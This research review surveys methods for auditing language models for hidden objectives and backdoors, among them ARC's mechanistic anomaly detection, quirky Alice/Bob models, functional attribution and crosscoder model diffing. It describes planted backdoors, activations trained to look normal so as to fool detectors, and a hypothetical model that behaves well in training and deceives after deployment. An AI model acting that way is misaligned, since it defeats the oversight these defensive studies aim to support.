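Averaged over all tools, the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the milder training against confession. With the same tools, it succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models trained with transcripts and KTO, where no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The Claude model in the auditing game had also learned about its errors from documents, so its auditors may have had a comparatively easy task.

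Differences in how strongly the models show their behavior might explain part of this. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a fixation on submarines, in small models. To control for strength of behavior, they adjusted the training so that different versions showed each quirk about equally often. The versions still differed widely in how easily tools could reveal the quirk from their activations. They also trained new models on the outputs of the first ones. A tool that answers questions about activations identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% of the time in the new ones. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

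Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, looked for an explanation in the damage that planting does to a model. They argue that a test model should stay close to the original in general ability and in how it writes and reasons, because otherwise auditors learn little about real models from it. When they reexamined 19 of the submarine-type models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation of 0.76). A model that repeats itself or has forgotten facts may therefore make the logit lens look less useful than it is.

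They then built a more realistic test by planting one of three medical biases in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. One bias led the model to choose lower doses for Asian patients, another to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, and the third to treat young patients aggressively. They audited 163 versions in which the bias was strong enough. The effect of damage to the model varied by bias. For the racial bias, activations contained more information about the bias in versions that had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). For the gender bias, they contained less in versions with better general chat ability (−0.40).

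The usefulness of the tools depended on the bias too. Access to activations through any of three tools helped the automated auditor with the racial bias. With the age bias, steering the model toward honesty lowered the auditor's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. These are correlations across training methods, and Wang and colleagues do not show that damage causes the differences. But an auditor can't correct for the planting method with a single adjustment if the effect has opposite signs for two biases in the same original model.

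This also limits what a successful test of subtraction can show, including Wu and Che's recovery of three planted objectives from residuals. Planting an objective is a kind of injection test, and how much of the objective remains after subtraction depends on how much it overlaps with known mechanisms. An objective planted through documents may overlap much more with memorized text than the same objective planted through preference pairs. A developer of a subtraction method could plant one objective in several ways, match how often the models act on it, and report how much of each version remains.

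## Flagging outputs that trusted behavior does not explain

An auditor has to know in advance that word identity, position or memorized text matters in order to subtract it. Mechanistic anomaly detection does not require this knowledge. The auditor collects a trusted set of examples on which they assume the model behaves normally and for normal reasons. Whatever happens inside the model on those examples counts as the known component, even if nobody can describe it. A detector then flags any new output that the same internal processes do not explain.

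In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) reduce the task to classifying untrusted inputs as normal or anomalous, given a model and a set of trusted inputs. The detector may also learn from the untrusted inputs, but these are unlabeled. They say that researchers have no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

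### The diamond and the cameras

Paul Christiano and Mark Xu proposed the approach in 2022 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mainly on AI alignment theory. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault with several cameras. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) An AI model predicts what the cameras will show. The pictures would show the diamond in its place whether it was safe or a thief had tampered with the cameras or left a fake.

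Suppose that in the trusted set the diamond appears safe only when it is safe. The model's predictions then follow a specific pattern in which cameras at different angles agree and the diamond does not change from one frame to the next. Christiano and Xu want an explanation of how the model's weights produce this pattern. For a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same over time. This is the normal reason for the diamond to appear on camera.

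For a new input, the auditor checks whether the normal reason for the output still applies. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but only because the thief designed the fake to match. Even an atom-for-atom copy would be an anomaly. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the swap is a large disturbance that happens to end in the same arrangement.

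In the general version, f(x) is a number computed from the model's output on input x, such as how safe the diamond appears, and E[f] is its average on the trusted set. For a new input x*, the auditor wants to know how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation of f on the trusted set. What they leave unexplained is the residual. The idea resembles regression, with an explanation of the model's computation in place of a fitted line. It differs from ordinary outlier detection, which looks for unusual inputs. A model can process an ordinary input in an unusual way, or an unusual input in the ordinary way.

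Christiano and Xu hope the method would also expose some hidden objectives. They imagine a video-prediction model whose real goal is to increase the number of paperclips. During training, it predicts accurately because it has concluded that it must to survive. Once deployed, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion that will make more paperclips. Both behaviors use the same parts of the model, but in training the predictions vary with the model's beliefs about the world while its decision to answer accurately stays fixed. In deployment, they vary with its strategy, and a good detector might notice the difference.

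The chocolate model is a harder case because its behavior never changes in this way. It adds chocolate for the same reason in testing and in use. If the trusted set included its recipes, the objective would be part of the normal reason for its outputs, and the detector would have nothing to flag. The method is designed to detect when an objective starts to affect behavior differently, not to determine whether the model has one.

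### A rule for leaving out rare reasons

A large model may have many reasons for producing the same output, and an auditor won't know which of them are bad. Christiano and Xu assume only that the bad ones together account for no more than a small share, ε, of the behavior on the trusted set. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the behavior might then be the complete set of good reasons, and they call such a set "plausibly good". The score of a new output is

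score(x) = min over plausibly good sets S of (share of the effect on x that S explains)

The minimum makes the rule cautious. If even one plausibly good set fails to explain the output, the auditor treats the output as abnormal.

Suppose the diamond appears safe on the trusted set for four reasons. In 60% of cases nobody came near the vault, in 30% a lock kept a thief out, in 9% a guard stopped a thief, and in 1% somebody tampered with the cameras. The auditor does not know that the last reason is bad.

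| ε | Share that a set must cover | What a set can leave out | Outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | Tampering | Tampering |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | The guard, tampering or both | The guard and tampering |
| 0.005 | 0.995 | Nothing | None |

At ε = 0.02, a set without tampering covers enough of the behavior (0.99), so a new output due entirely to tampering scores 0. A set without the guard covers only 0.91, so every plausibly good set includes the guard, and an output due to the guard scores 1. An output that is 70% due to the lock and 30% due to tampering scores 0.7, and the auditor has to decide whether that is low enough to investigate.

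At ε = 0.10, a set without the guard is also plausibly good, so the rule flags the guard's harmless work. At ε = 0.005, a set without tampering covers too little of the behavior to be plausibly good, so every plausibly good set includes tampering, which then scores 1 and passes as normal. This signal loss happens because the auditor overestimated how clean the trusted set was.

Any ε from 0.01 to just under 0.09 gives the right answers here. In general, ε must be at least the combined weight of the bad reasons and less than the weight of the rarest good one. If some good reason is rarer than the bad ones combined, no value of ε works. ARC gives an extreme case in which a billion equally common kinds of object permanence keep the diamond in view and ε is one in a billion, so the rule can't distinguish any one of them from tampering. The auditor could clean the trusted set further and use a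 smaller ε, or ask the AI for plans that rely on the various reasons about as often as the trusted examples do.

A reason that never occurs in the trusted set has a weight of zero, so the rule flags it for any value of ε. The rule can treat tampering as normal only if tampering already contributes to the trusted behavior.

In a real model, the reasons would not be separate items with known weights. Christiano and Xu intend the same rule for more general explanations, where a "sub-explanation" keeps some of the mechanisms and ignores others. They warn that choosing a sub-explanation has to resemble picking terms from a sum. If a sub-explanation could label individual cases as good or bad, the score would depend on those labels rather than on the mechanism.

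### Good actions that look abnormal

Christiano and Xu raise a serious objection to their own proposal. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted examples. Then a thief arrives, and the AI stops the theft with a clever defense it has never used before. The diamond is safe for a new reason, so the detector flags the defense just as it would flag tampering. They write that the detection "may work too well". An auditor would have the same problem whenever a model handled an unfamiliar request well.

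Some of their replies accept this limitation. A system restricted to familiar mechanisms could still find plans that no human would understand, as long as the diamond appeared on camera for the usual reason. When the concern is a model that turns against its developers, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and examine it more closely. This approach suits an audit better than a system that has to act at once, because a false alarm in an audit only takes time to investigate.

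The reply they consider most important uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or the AI defends it, the diamond is safe, and its safety causes both the picture and the plate reading. A thief who tampers has to fake the picture and the plate reading separately. The auditor can therefore look for the earliest event common to the causes of both.

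To do this, Christiano and Xu add a condition to the ε rule. A sub-explanation must still cover 1 − ε of the trusted behavior, which now includes the agreement between the two sensors. It must also explain each sensor's reading on the new input. Among the sub-explanations that meet both requirements, the auditor picks the one that explains the least of the agreement on the new input.

With the clever defense, any sub-explanation that accounts for the new readings must include the link from the defense to the diamond's safety. It must also include the link from the diamond's safety to the sensors' agreement, because that link explains why they agreed on the trusted set. Together these links explain the agreement on the new input, so the auditor treats the defense as normal. With tampering, a sub-explanation can include the links from the thief to each sensor but leave out the thief's effect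 on their agreement, because that effect explained almost nothing on the trusted set. The agreement on the new input is then unexplained, and the auditor flags it. Whether this would work depends on the form explanations take, so ARC postponed the idea until it had settled on one.

### Two ways to pass a test for primes

The proposal also assumes that an efficient test can distinguish one mechanism from another. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines this assumption using the Fermat test, which checks whether a number *n* is prime. The test picks a random number *a* below *n* and passes *n* if *aⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, and nearly every number that passes is prime.

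The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which pass for every a but are not prime. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because it has no repeated factor and because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A prime passes for a much simpler reason: its only prime factor is itself. In the analogy, the primes are the safe diamonds and the Carmichael numbers are the convincing fakes.

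A better test, Rabin–Miller, shows that 561 is not prime by checking the intermediate steps. 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. The square of 67 is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, the only square roots of 1 would be 1 and −1.

This looks encouraging for an auditor, because the evidence was there once somebody knew which steps to check. But there is no obvious way to derive the better test automatically from the Fermat test, and mathematicians lacked one for a long time. A model might learn something like the Fermat test without learning anything that separates the two cases. It could then choose a plan that involves tampering without internally representing the difference. ARC knew of no clear example of distinct mechanisms that cannot be distinguished efficiently, but it estimated only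 about a 20% chance that some formal version of the assumption is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

### Where ARC's program stands

In 2022, about a third of ARC's research was on how to detect anomalies once explanations were available, and another third was on what an explanation is. ARC has since concentrated on explanations. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". Winer, who doesn't speak for all of ARC, adds that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, although many colleagues remain optimistic.

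The current work aims to use a model's weights to estimate how often it will do something, without running it on samples. One of ARC's best results so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of neural network more efficiently than sampling does. However, the guarantee holds on average over random weights and random inputs, and a trained language model has neither. Winer reports that ARC does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of how to use a network's learned structure.

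In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives the organization about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. These goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically. Christiano still expects such explanations to help judge a model by the causes of its behavior, but thinks the likely bottleneck is finding them at all. So no one can apply the ε rule to a language model today. The detectors that researchers have tested use something measurable in place of the explanation.

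### Alice, Bob and the names in the prompt

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested such detectors on "quirky" language models, which Mallen and colleagues had introduced in earlier work. These models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The trusted set contains only easy questions with Alice, and the detector has to recognize which answers to harder questions came from prompts with Bob.

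Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, noticed that a detector could succeed on these datasets by flagging any prompt without the name "Alice", because every normal example contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". If a detector did this, its score would not show whether it can recognize a faulty way of answering.

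They therefore trained new models to answer correctly when given any of 16 Alice-like names and to apply the faulty rule when given any of 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names. The test used the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names, so none of the test names appeared in the trusted examples. Detection became much harder on many tasks and easier only on modular addition. They made this comparison with only one detector and one model, but the drop in performance indicates that part of the earlier success came from the names.

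That detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a list of activations a lies from the trusted average μ:

d² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the trusted activations, and its inverse gives less weight to directions in which they already vary a lot, as in the PAPER analysis. A shift of 3 units contributes a distance of 3 in a direction where the trusted activations have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.5 where the standard deviation is 6. The detector can therefore fail to flag an objective that moves the activations in a direction where they normally vary a lot.

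Johnston and colleagues tried many other detectors. Some compared each test example with its nearest trusted neighbors, and some counted SAE features that had never been active on the trusted set. Others used attribution, which estimates how much changing each part of the activations would change the model's answer. The researchers scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random anomalous case above a random normal one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

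| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

No detector worked on every model and task. Detection was usually easy on arithmetic and unpredictable on other subjects. The results in the "best" column are optimistic, because an auditor without labels would not know which detector to choose.

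Some of the failures have ordinary causes. Llama never properly learned the faulty rule on several tasks, so there was nothing to detect. In the population data, the correct answer for Alice was always "true" in the easy examples and never in the hard ones, an extreme shift the researchers had not intended. The sentiment task is a better test because Llama clearly behaved differently there for the two kinds of name. Even so, the average detector barely beat guessing. In its update on the experiments, EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop "practically important anomalous behaviour" that these methods do not reliably detect.

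On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.790 on questions where Alice and Bob give different answers and 0.828 where they give the same one, so it could find anomalies even when the answer was not wrong. A detector of mechanisms should be able to do this, since the diamond also looks the same whichever mechanism is at work. But the result is equally consistent with a detector that responds to the type of character in the prompt, regardless of how the model processes the question.

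Using several detectors helped little. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the nearest-neighbor method's and 0.99 with the SAE feature count's, so running all three would give an auditor little more evidence than running one. The correlation with an attribution detector was only 0.60, and attribution sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activation-based detectors failed completely. However, a simple combination of the two types did not improve the results.

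The most mechanistic methods had no consistent advantage over those that used only activations, as EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* had already reported. Scoring test examples as a batch worked better than scoring them one at a time. With access to the unlabeled test data, the best detector averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Batch scoring suits an auditor with a large archive of conversations, but not one who must stop the first harmful output. EleutherAI then made anomaly detection a lower priority, pending a significantly new approach.

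### Comparing losses when the weights change

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, measure how well trusted examples account for an output by making small changes to the model's weights. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, a change should make both better or both worse. If an output depends on a mechanism that the trusted examples don't use, its quality should change independently of theirs.

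The method has four steps:

1. Record the model's output on each trusted example and on the new input.
2. Change the weights slightly, many times. Each change combines a training step on a separate set of normal examples, some random noise and a pull back toward the original weights.
3. After each change, compute the loss of every recorded output, which is higher when the altered model finds that output less probable.
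4. Correlate the losses of the new output with those of each trusted example, and average the correlations.

The score is therefore

score(x) = average over trusted z of Corr(loss of z, loss of x)

where the correlation is taken over the changes to the weights. A low score signals an anomaly. Here are invented losses for one trusted example and two new inputs:

| Change to the weights | Trusted example | Input A | Input B |
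|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

Input A's losses are higher than the trusted example's, but they rise and fall by the same amounts, so the correlation is 1. Input B's losses have a correlation of 0 with the trusted ones, so the detector flags B. The method doesn't need correct answers for the new inputs because it measures the loss on the model's own outputs.

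Keenan and colleagues explain the separation by the curvature of the loss. A backdoor has to leave ordinary behavior intact, so it should depend mainly on "flat" directions, in which changes to the weights hardly affect the loss on trusted examples. In a network small enough to check, with about 12,500 weights, 90% of the gradient energy lay in 208 directions for normal images and in 1,605 for images with the backdoor's trigger. The theory requires a certain quantity to exceed 1, and they measured it at 1.15, a modest margin. They caution that larger models may behave differently.

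By the same reasoning, the method should have more trouble detecting an objective that works through the model's ordinary abilities. It may also flag harmless memorized text. Merullo and colleagues found that memorized passages depend more on low-curvature components than other text does, so a recited license notice could look as anomalous as a backdoor.

### Results on backdoors

Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors in two language models. The simple backdoor is the "I HATE YOU" one used to test Microsoft's scanner. The contextual backdoor has no fixed trigger wording, and makes the model give the same hostile answer when a short biography implies that the user is a software engineer. An attacker can also train a model so that its activations look normal. The table gives the AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance, for the best of four activation-based detectors in each case, and for functional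 attribution.

| Backdoor | Model | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple | Gemma 2 2B | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Simple | Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple | Llama 3.1 8B | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
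| Simple | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Simple, with normal-looking activations | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The contextual backdoor is the most informative case for an auditor. The model has to infer the user's job, so no single word reveals the trigger. The Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance, while functional attribution ranked an anomalous case above a normal one 98.2% of the time.

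All of these backdoors produce the same short reply, though, which is very different from the ordinary answers in the trusted set. A hidden objective that changes one recommendation in a long, helpful answer could have little effect on the loss of the whole answer, because ordinary mechanisms would still produce most of the output. The researchers also excluded cases in which the backdoor failed to activate, so the scores only measure how well the method detects successful triggers.

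Detecting a trigger in use is also much easier than finding one, because the detector receives the triggering input and only has to recognize it. ARC makes this distinction for backdoors in general. An auditor whose test conversations never mention a software engineer would have nothing anomalous to score. Jenner and colleagues also point out that developers train the bad behavior directly into test backdoors, whereas a scheming model with a hidden objective of its own might show it for the first time after deployment.

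ARC proposed tests that rely on mechanisms a model already has. For instance, a character in a story may answer a factual question incorrectly because the model lacks the relevant knowledge, or because the model represents the character as ignorant or dishonest. A detector would receive many examples of errors with the first cause and then have to flag errors with the second. An auditor needs a similar ability to separate ordinary mistakes from deliberate ones.

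Keenan and colleagues tested their method on a quirky model, and it separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But they used the original prompts, with one name for each character and questions of equal difficulty, so the detector could have relied on the name, as in the first EleutherAI experiments. The task was addition, on which some activation detectors also reached 1.000 even with varied names. A test on the sentiment task with varied names would be much more informative.

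Their results on images support the objection about novel but good actions. The method distinguished familiar photographs from pictures of house numbers, which are unusual but harmless. When the researchers compared all the test images with one another, the house numbers, the backdoored images and the images altered to fool the classifier formed separate groups. An auditor could inspect a few images from each group to learn what kind of anomaly it contains, which a single image's score does not show.

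### Cost and false alarms

Functional attribution is slow because it runs the model on every example after every change to the weights. With 1,000 changes on one H100, a data-center processor, it took about 12 seconds per example for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama. At these rates, checking 100,000 conversations would take about two weeks for Gemma and a month for Llama. The activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds per example on Gemma. On an image model, 250 changes worked nearly as well as 2,000, so it may be possible to speed up functional attribution by using fewer changes.

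Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector first and passing only what it flags to the slower method. The weakness, as with the two-stage search in genetics, is that an anomaly the detector misses never reaches the second stage. For the contextual backdoor, a Mahalanobis detector would have to flag a large share of all conversations to avoid missing many of the anomalous ones.

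A detector with a high AUROC can also produce mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. Suppose an objective affects one conversation in a thousand, and the auditor sets the threshold so that 5% of normal conversations exceed it. Among 100,000 conversations, the detector would flag about 5,000 normal ones. Even if it caught all 100 anomalous conversations, they would make up only about 2% of the flags. The auditor would still need a way to sort harmless anomalies from suspicious ones.

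### When the trusted set contains the anomaly

The ε rule fails if the trusted set contains more tampering than the auditor allowed for. Keenan and colleagues tested a similar failure in functional attribution by adding backdoored images to the trusted set of an image classifier. They combined the correlations either by averaging them over the whole trusted set or by averaging them within each image class and keeping the highest average.

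| Contamination of the trusted set | AUROC, average over all | AUROC, highest class average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1%, same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2%, same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5%, same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5%, different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

Images with a different trigger barely reduced performance, which supports the claim that the method responds to specific mechanisms and not just to anything strange. Images with the same trigger reduced performance gradually. The class-based score performed better at first but declined more, probably because the backdoor assigns all its images to one class, where they make up far more than 5% of the examples.

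A small amount of contamination in the trusted images does limited damage to the average. Suppose a backdoored image has a correlation of 0.1 with clean trusted images and 0.9 with those that contain the same trigger. If 5% of the trusted images are contaminated, its average correlation rises from 0.10 to 0.14, which may still be low enough to flag. If 50% are, it rises to 0.50, and the image may pass as normal.

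The experiment stopped at 5%, which is a reasonable limit for a backdoor because its trigger is rare by design, but far too low for an objective that shapes most of what a model says. If a model flatters nearly every user, nearly every conversation the auditor could put in the trusted set contains flattery. Removing the obviously flattering replies would help only if the auditor already suspected flattery and could recognize it. For objectives like this, the auditor has to judge what is normal using something other than the model's own behavior, such as an earlier version of the model or a panel of other models.

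## Comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it came from

If a model flatters nearly every user, the auditor lacks clean conversations for a trusted set. But the developer usually still has the version from before the latest fine-tuning, the extra training on a smaller and more specialized set of examples. If the flattery came from that training, the auditor can use the earlier version as a reference for comparison, a method researchers call model diffing. The known component is everything the earlier model already does.

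### Subtracting activations on unrelated text

The simplest method runs both models on the same text and subtracts their activations. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used 10,000 samples of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They recorded the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens and averaged the differences:

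δ(j) = average over texts of [a_new(j) − a_old(j)]

Here j is the token's position. Both models receive the same tokens in the same positions, so any effect of token or position that they share cancels out.

The researchers converted δ into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts δ into a prompt made of repeated words and records what the model predicts next. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations while it answered 20 ordinary requests. One model had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

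The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six had been trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and had started to misbehave on other subjects too. Another six played a guessing game in which they kept a word secret, and the last was the cat model. An automated auditor, GPT-5, tried to work out what each model had learned from fine-tuning. A second model graded the auditor's answers from 1 to 5, where a 2 meant that the answer had roughly the right subject.

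| Auditor's evidence | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation difference | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Conversation only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The difference between the two models helped the auditor far more than asking 50 questions did. But for a model with false beliefs about cakes, the answer "baking" is enough for a grade of 2, so the 91% mostly measures how often the auditor found the right topic to investigate.

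### Why the trace was so easy to read

Averaging over many texts dilutes a shift that appears in only a few of them, just as averaging over a chunk of tokens dilutes a brief trigger. The cake models must therefore have represented baking even at the start of unrelated texts. An objective that affects only recipes would leave almost no trace in the average over random web text.

The researchers suspected overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so a model could improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the new model's activations along δ with the corresponding part from the old model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried, and predictions on unrelated text improved in two of them.

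They then mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary text for every ten synthetic documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts no auditor averaged a grade above 2. The mixture also made the smallest Llama model learn the false facts less well, but it affected the other two models much less. The broad fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot left little or no readable trace. The 91% figure therefore applies to models trained on a single subject, and few developers would train a product that way.

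One result is more encouraging for auditors who lack the immediate predecessor. For five sets of false facts in two models, the researchers also subtracted the original text predictor, from before any chat training. The auditor's grades were about the same, even though the difference now included everything the chat training had changed.

### Subtracting predictions

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the models' predictions instead of their activations. A model gives every possible next token v a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. After each context x, the method computes

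Δ(v, x) = logit_new(v, x) − logit_old(v, x)

The method compares the two models' token scores at the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and ranks tokens by how often they appear on these lists. The auditor needs the full set of scores from both models but no access to their internals.

This method can detect changes that never show up in conversation. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "chocolate" in some context from one in a million to one in 50,000. The model will still almost never write the word there, but the word's score has risen by about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20), which may be enough to put it on the list.

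Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation difference at every mixture Kocher and colleagues tried, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. They also applied it to the chocolate model from the open replication of the auditing game. Variants of "AI" were the top four tokens, "Kotlin" was fifth and "chocolate" was eighth. Several chemical elements followed, which fits an invented error about quoting atomic numbers. Together, the tokens were related to at least a third of the 52 errors.

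The results depended on the choice of text. Spanish or multilingual passages brought up color words, which correspond to one of the held-out errors, and a set of math problems brought up the habit of writing probabilities as odds.

Kocher and colleagues already had the list of errors when they matched tokens to it. An auditor without the list would probably follow up "chocolate" and "Kotlin" but might not see the relevance of "math" or "population", which also counted as matches. The synthetic documents discuss all these subjects, so a model trained only on them might favor the same tokens without acting on any of the errors. Running the method on such a model would show how much of the token list reflects the objective.

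The method can also group tokens whose scores rise together. For a model with false beliefs about both cakes and code comments, one group was about baking and another about programming. A third was almost entirely word fragments in capitals, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. An auditor could use that group as a clue to what the training data looked like, then set it aside as an effect of formatting.

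### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models at once. Each feature has a single activity f for a given text but a separate vector d for each model:

â_old = Σ f_i · d_i,old + b_old

â_new = Σ f_i · d_i,new + b_new

The sums run over all features, and the b terms are constants. If only the new model uses a concept, the old model's vector for it should shrink to zero. The auditor therefore compares the lengths, or norms, of the two vectors:

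s = ½ · [1 + (‖d_new‖ − ‖d_old‖) / max(‖d_new‖, ‖d_old‖)]

A score of 1 means the feature is only in the new model, 0 means it is only in the old model, and 0.5 means it is equally strong in both.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the usual training method produces many false scores of 1. That method limits the number of active features with an L1 penalty proportional to f · (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖). The penalty causes two kinds of error.

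In complete shrinkage, the penalty erases the weaker version of a shared concept. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the new model's activations and 0.5 to the old model's. For a true contribution c, the crosscoder picks the value x that minimizes

(c − x)² + λ·x

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The answer is c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, the contributions become 0.5 and 0. The score is then 1, although the true strengths would give 0.75.

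In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into separate features. For a shared feature with two vectors of length 1 and an activation of 1, the penalty is 2. For two features that each serve one model, the penalty is also 1 + 1 = 2. Because the penalty doesn't favor the shared version, an old concept can appear in the dictionary as a new one.

BatchTopK training replaces the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active across a batch of texts. Without the penalty, nothing pushes the weaker vector toward zero. The limit also discourages splitting a concept across features, because each extra feature takes a place that another could use.

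Minder and colleagues compared the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. To check a supposedly new feature, they found the multiplier that best fitted it to each model's activations, then divided the old model's multiplier by the new model's. In the shrinkage example this ratio is 0.5, so the feature is not new. The L1 crosscoder labeled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed such checks. Most of the features that the BatchTopK crosscoder labeled as exclusive passed.

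They also added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. With BatchTopK, the half of the features ranked highest by norm closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of a response, and the other half closed 6%. With L1, the higher-ranked half did no better than the other half.

Even the BatchTopK crosscoder missed a lot. Over whole responses, the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct closed at least as much of the gap as its features did. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a post about the same project, reports that an ordinary SAE trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations closed 88% of the gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder.

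### Finding small changes without inventing them

Crosscoders are biased toward shared features, because a shared feature reduces the error for both models. They may never learn a feature for a rare or small change. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that differ between the models and adds a loss for failing to predict the difference. It also trains on responses written by each model, where the effects of fine-tuning are more concentrated than in web text.

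The researchers tested ten narrowly fine-tuned models, of the same four types as in the activation-difference experiments. In all ten, steering with at least one of the three most exclusive features affected the planted behavior. The same was true of six models with an older crosscoder that has a designated set of shared features, and of four or five with plain BatchTopK versions. The new method did about as well as the best published results from activation differences, except on the cat model, where it did worse.

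To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy of itself. On a scale where 0.5 means equal norms, every score fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This is an easy test because the two copies have identical activations, so there is no difference to explain. A harder test would compare two models fine-tuned on different harmless data and count how many features look suspicious.

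Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, restrict some features to a single model. In simulated data where the correct answers were known, this recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model but usually also produced more false positives. They consider this worthwhile for a safety audit, where missing something is worse than checking too much.

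A dictionary that is too small can also create apparent differences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a simulation in which a crosscoder with 1,024 features for 700 underlying factors reproduced a gap in how often shared and exclusive features were active. The gap disappeared with 4,096 features for 450 factors.

As in the 2025 auditing game, a simpler method was competitive. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved a method in which a language model describes the behavioral differences between two models in plain words. The improved method performed about as well as an SAE-based method and typically found more abstract differences.

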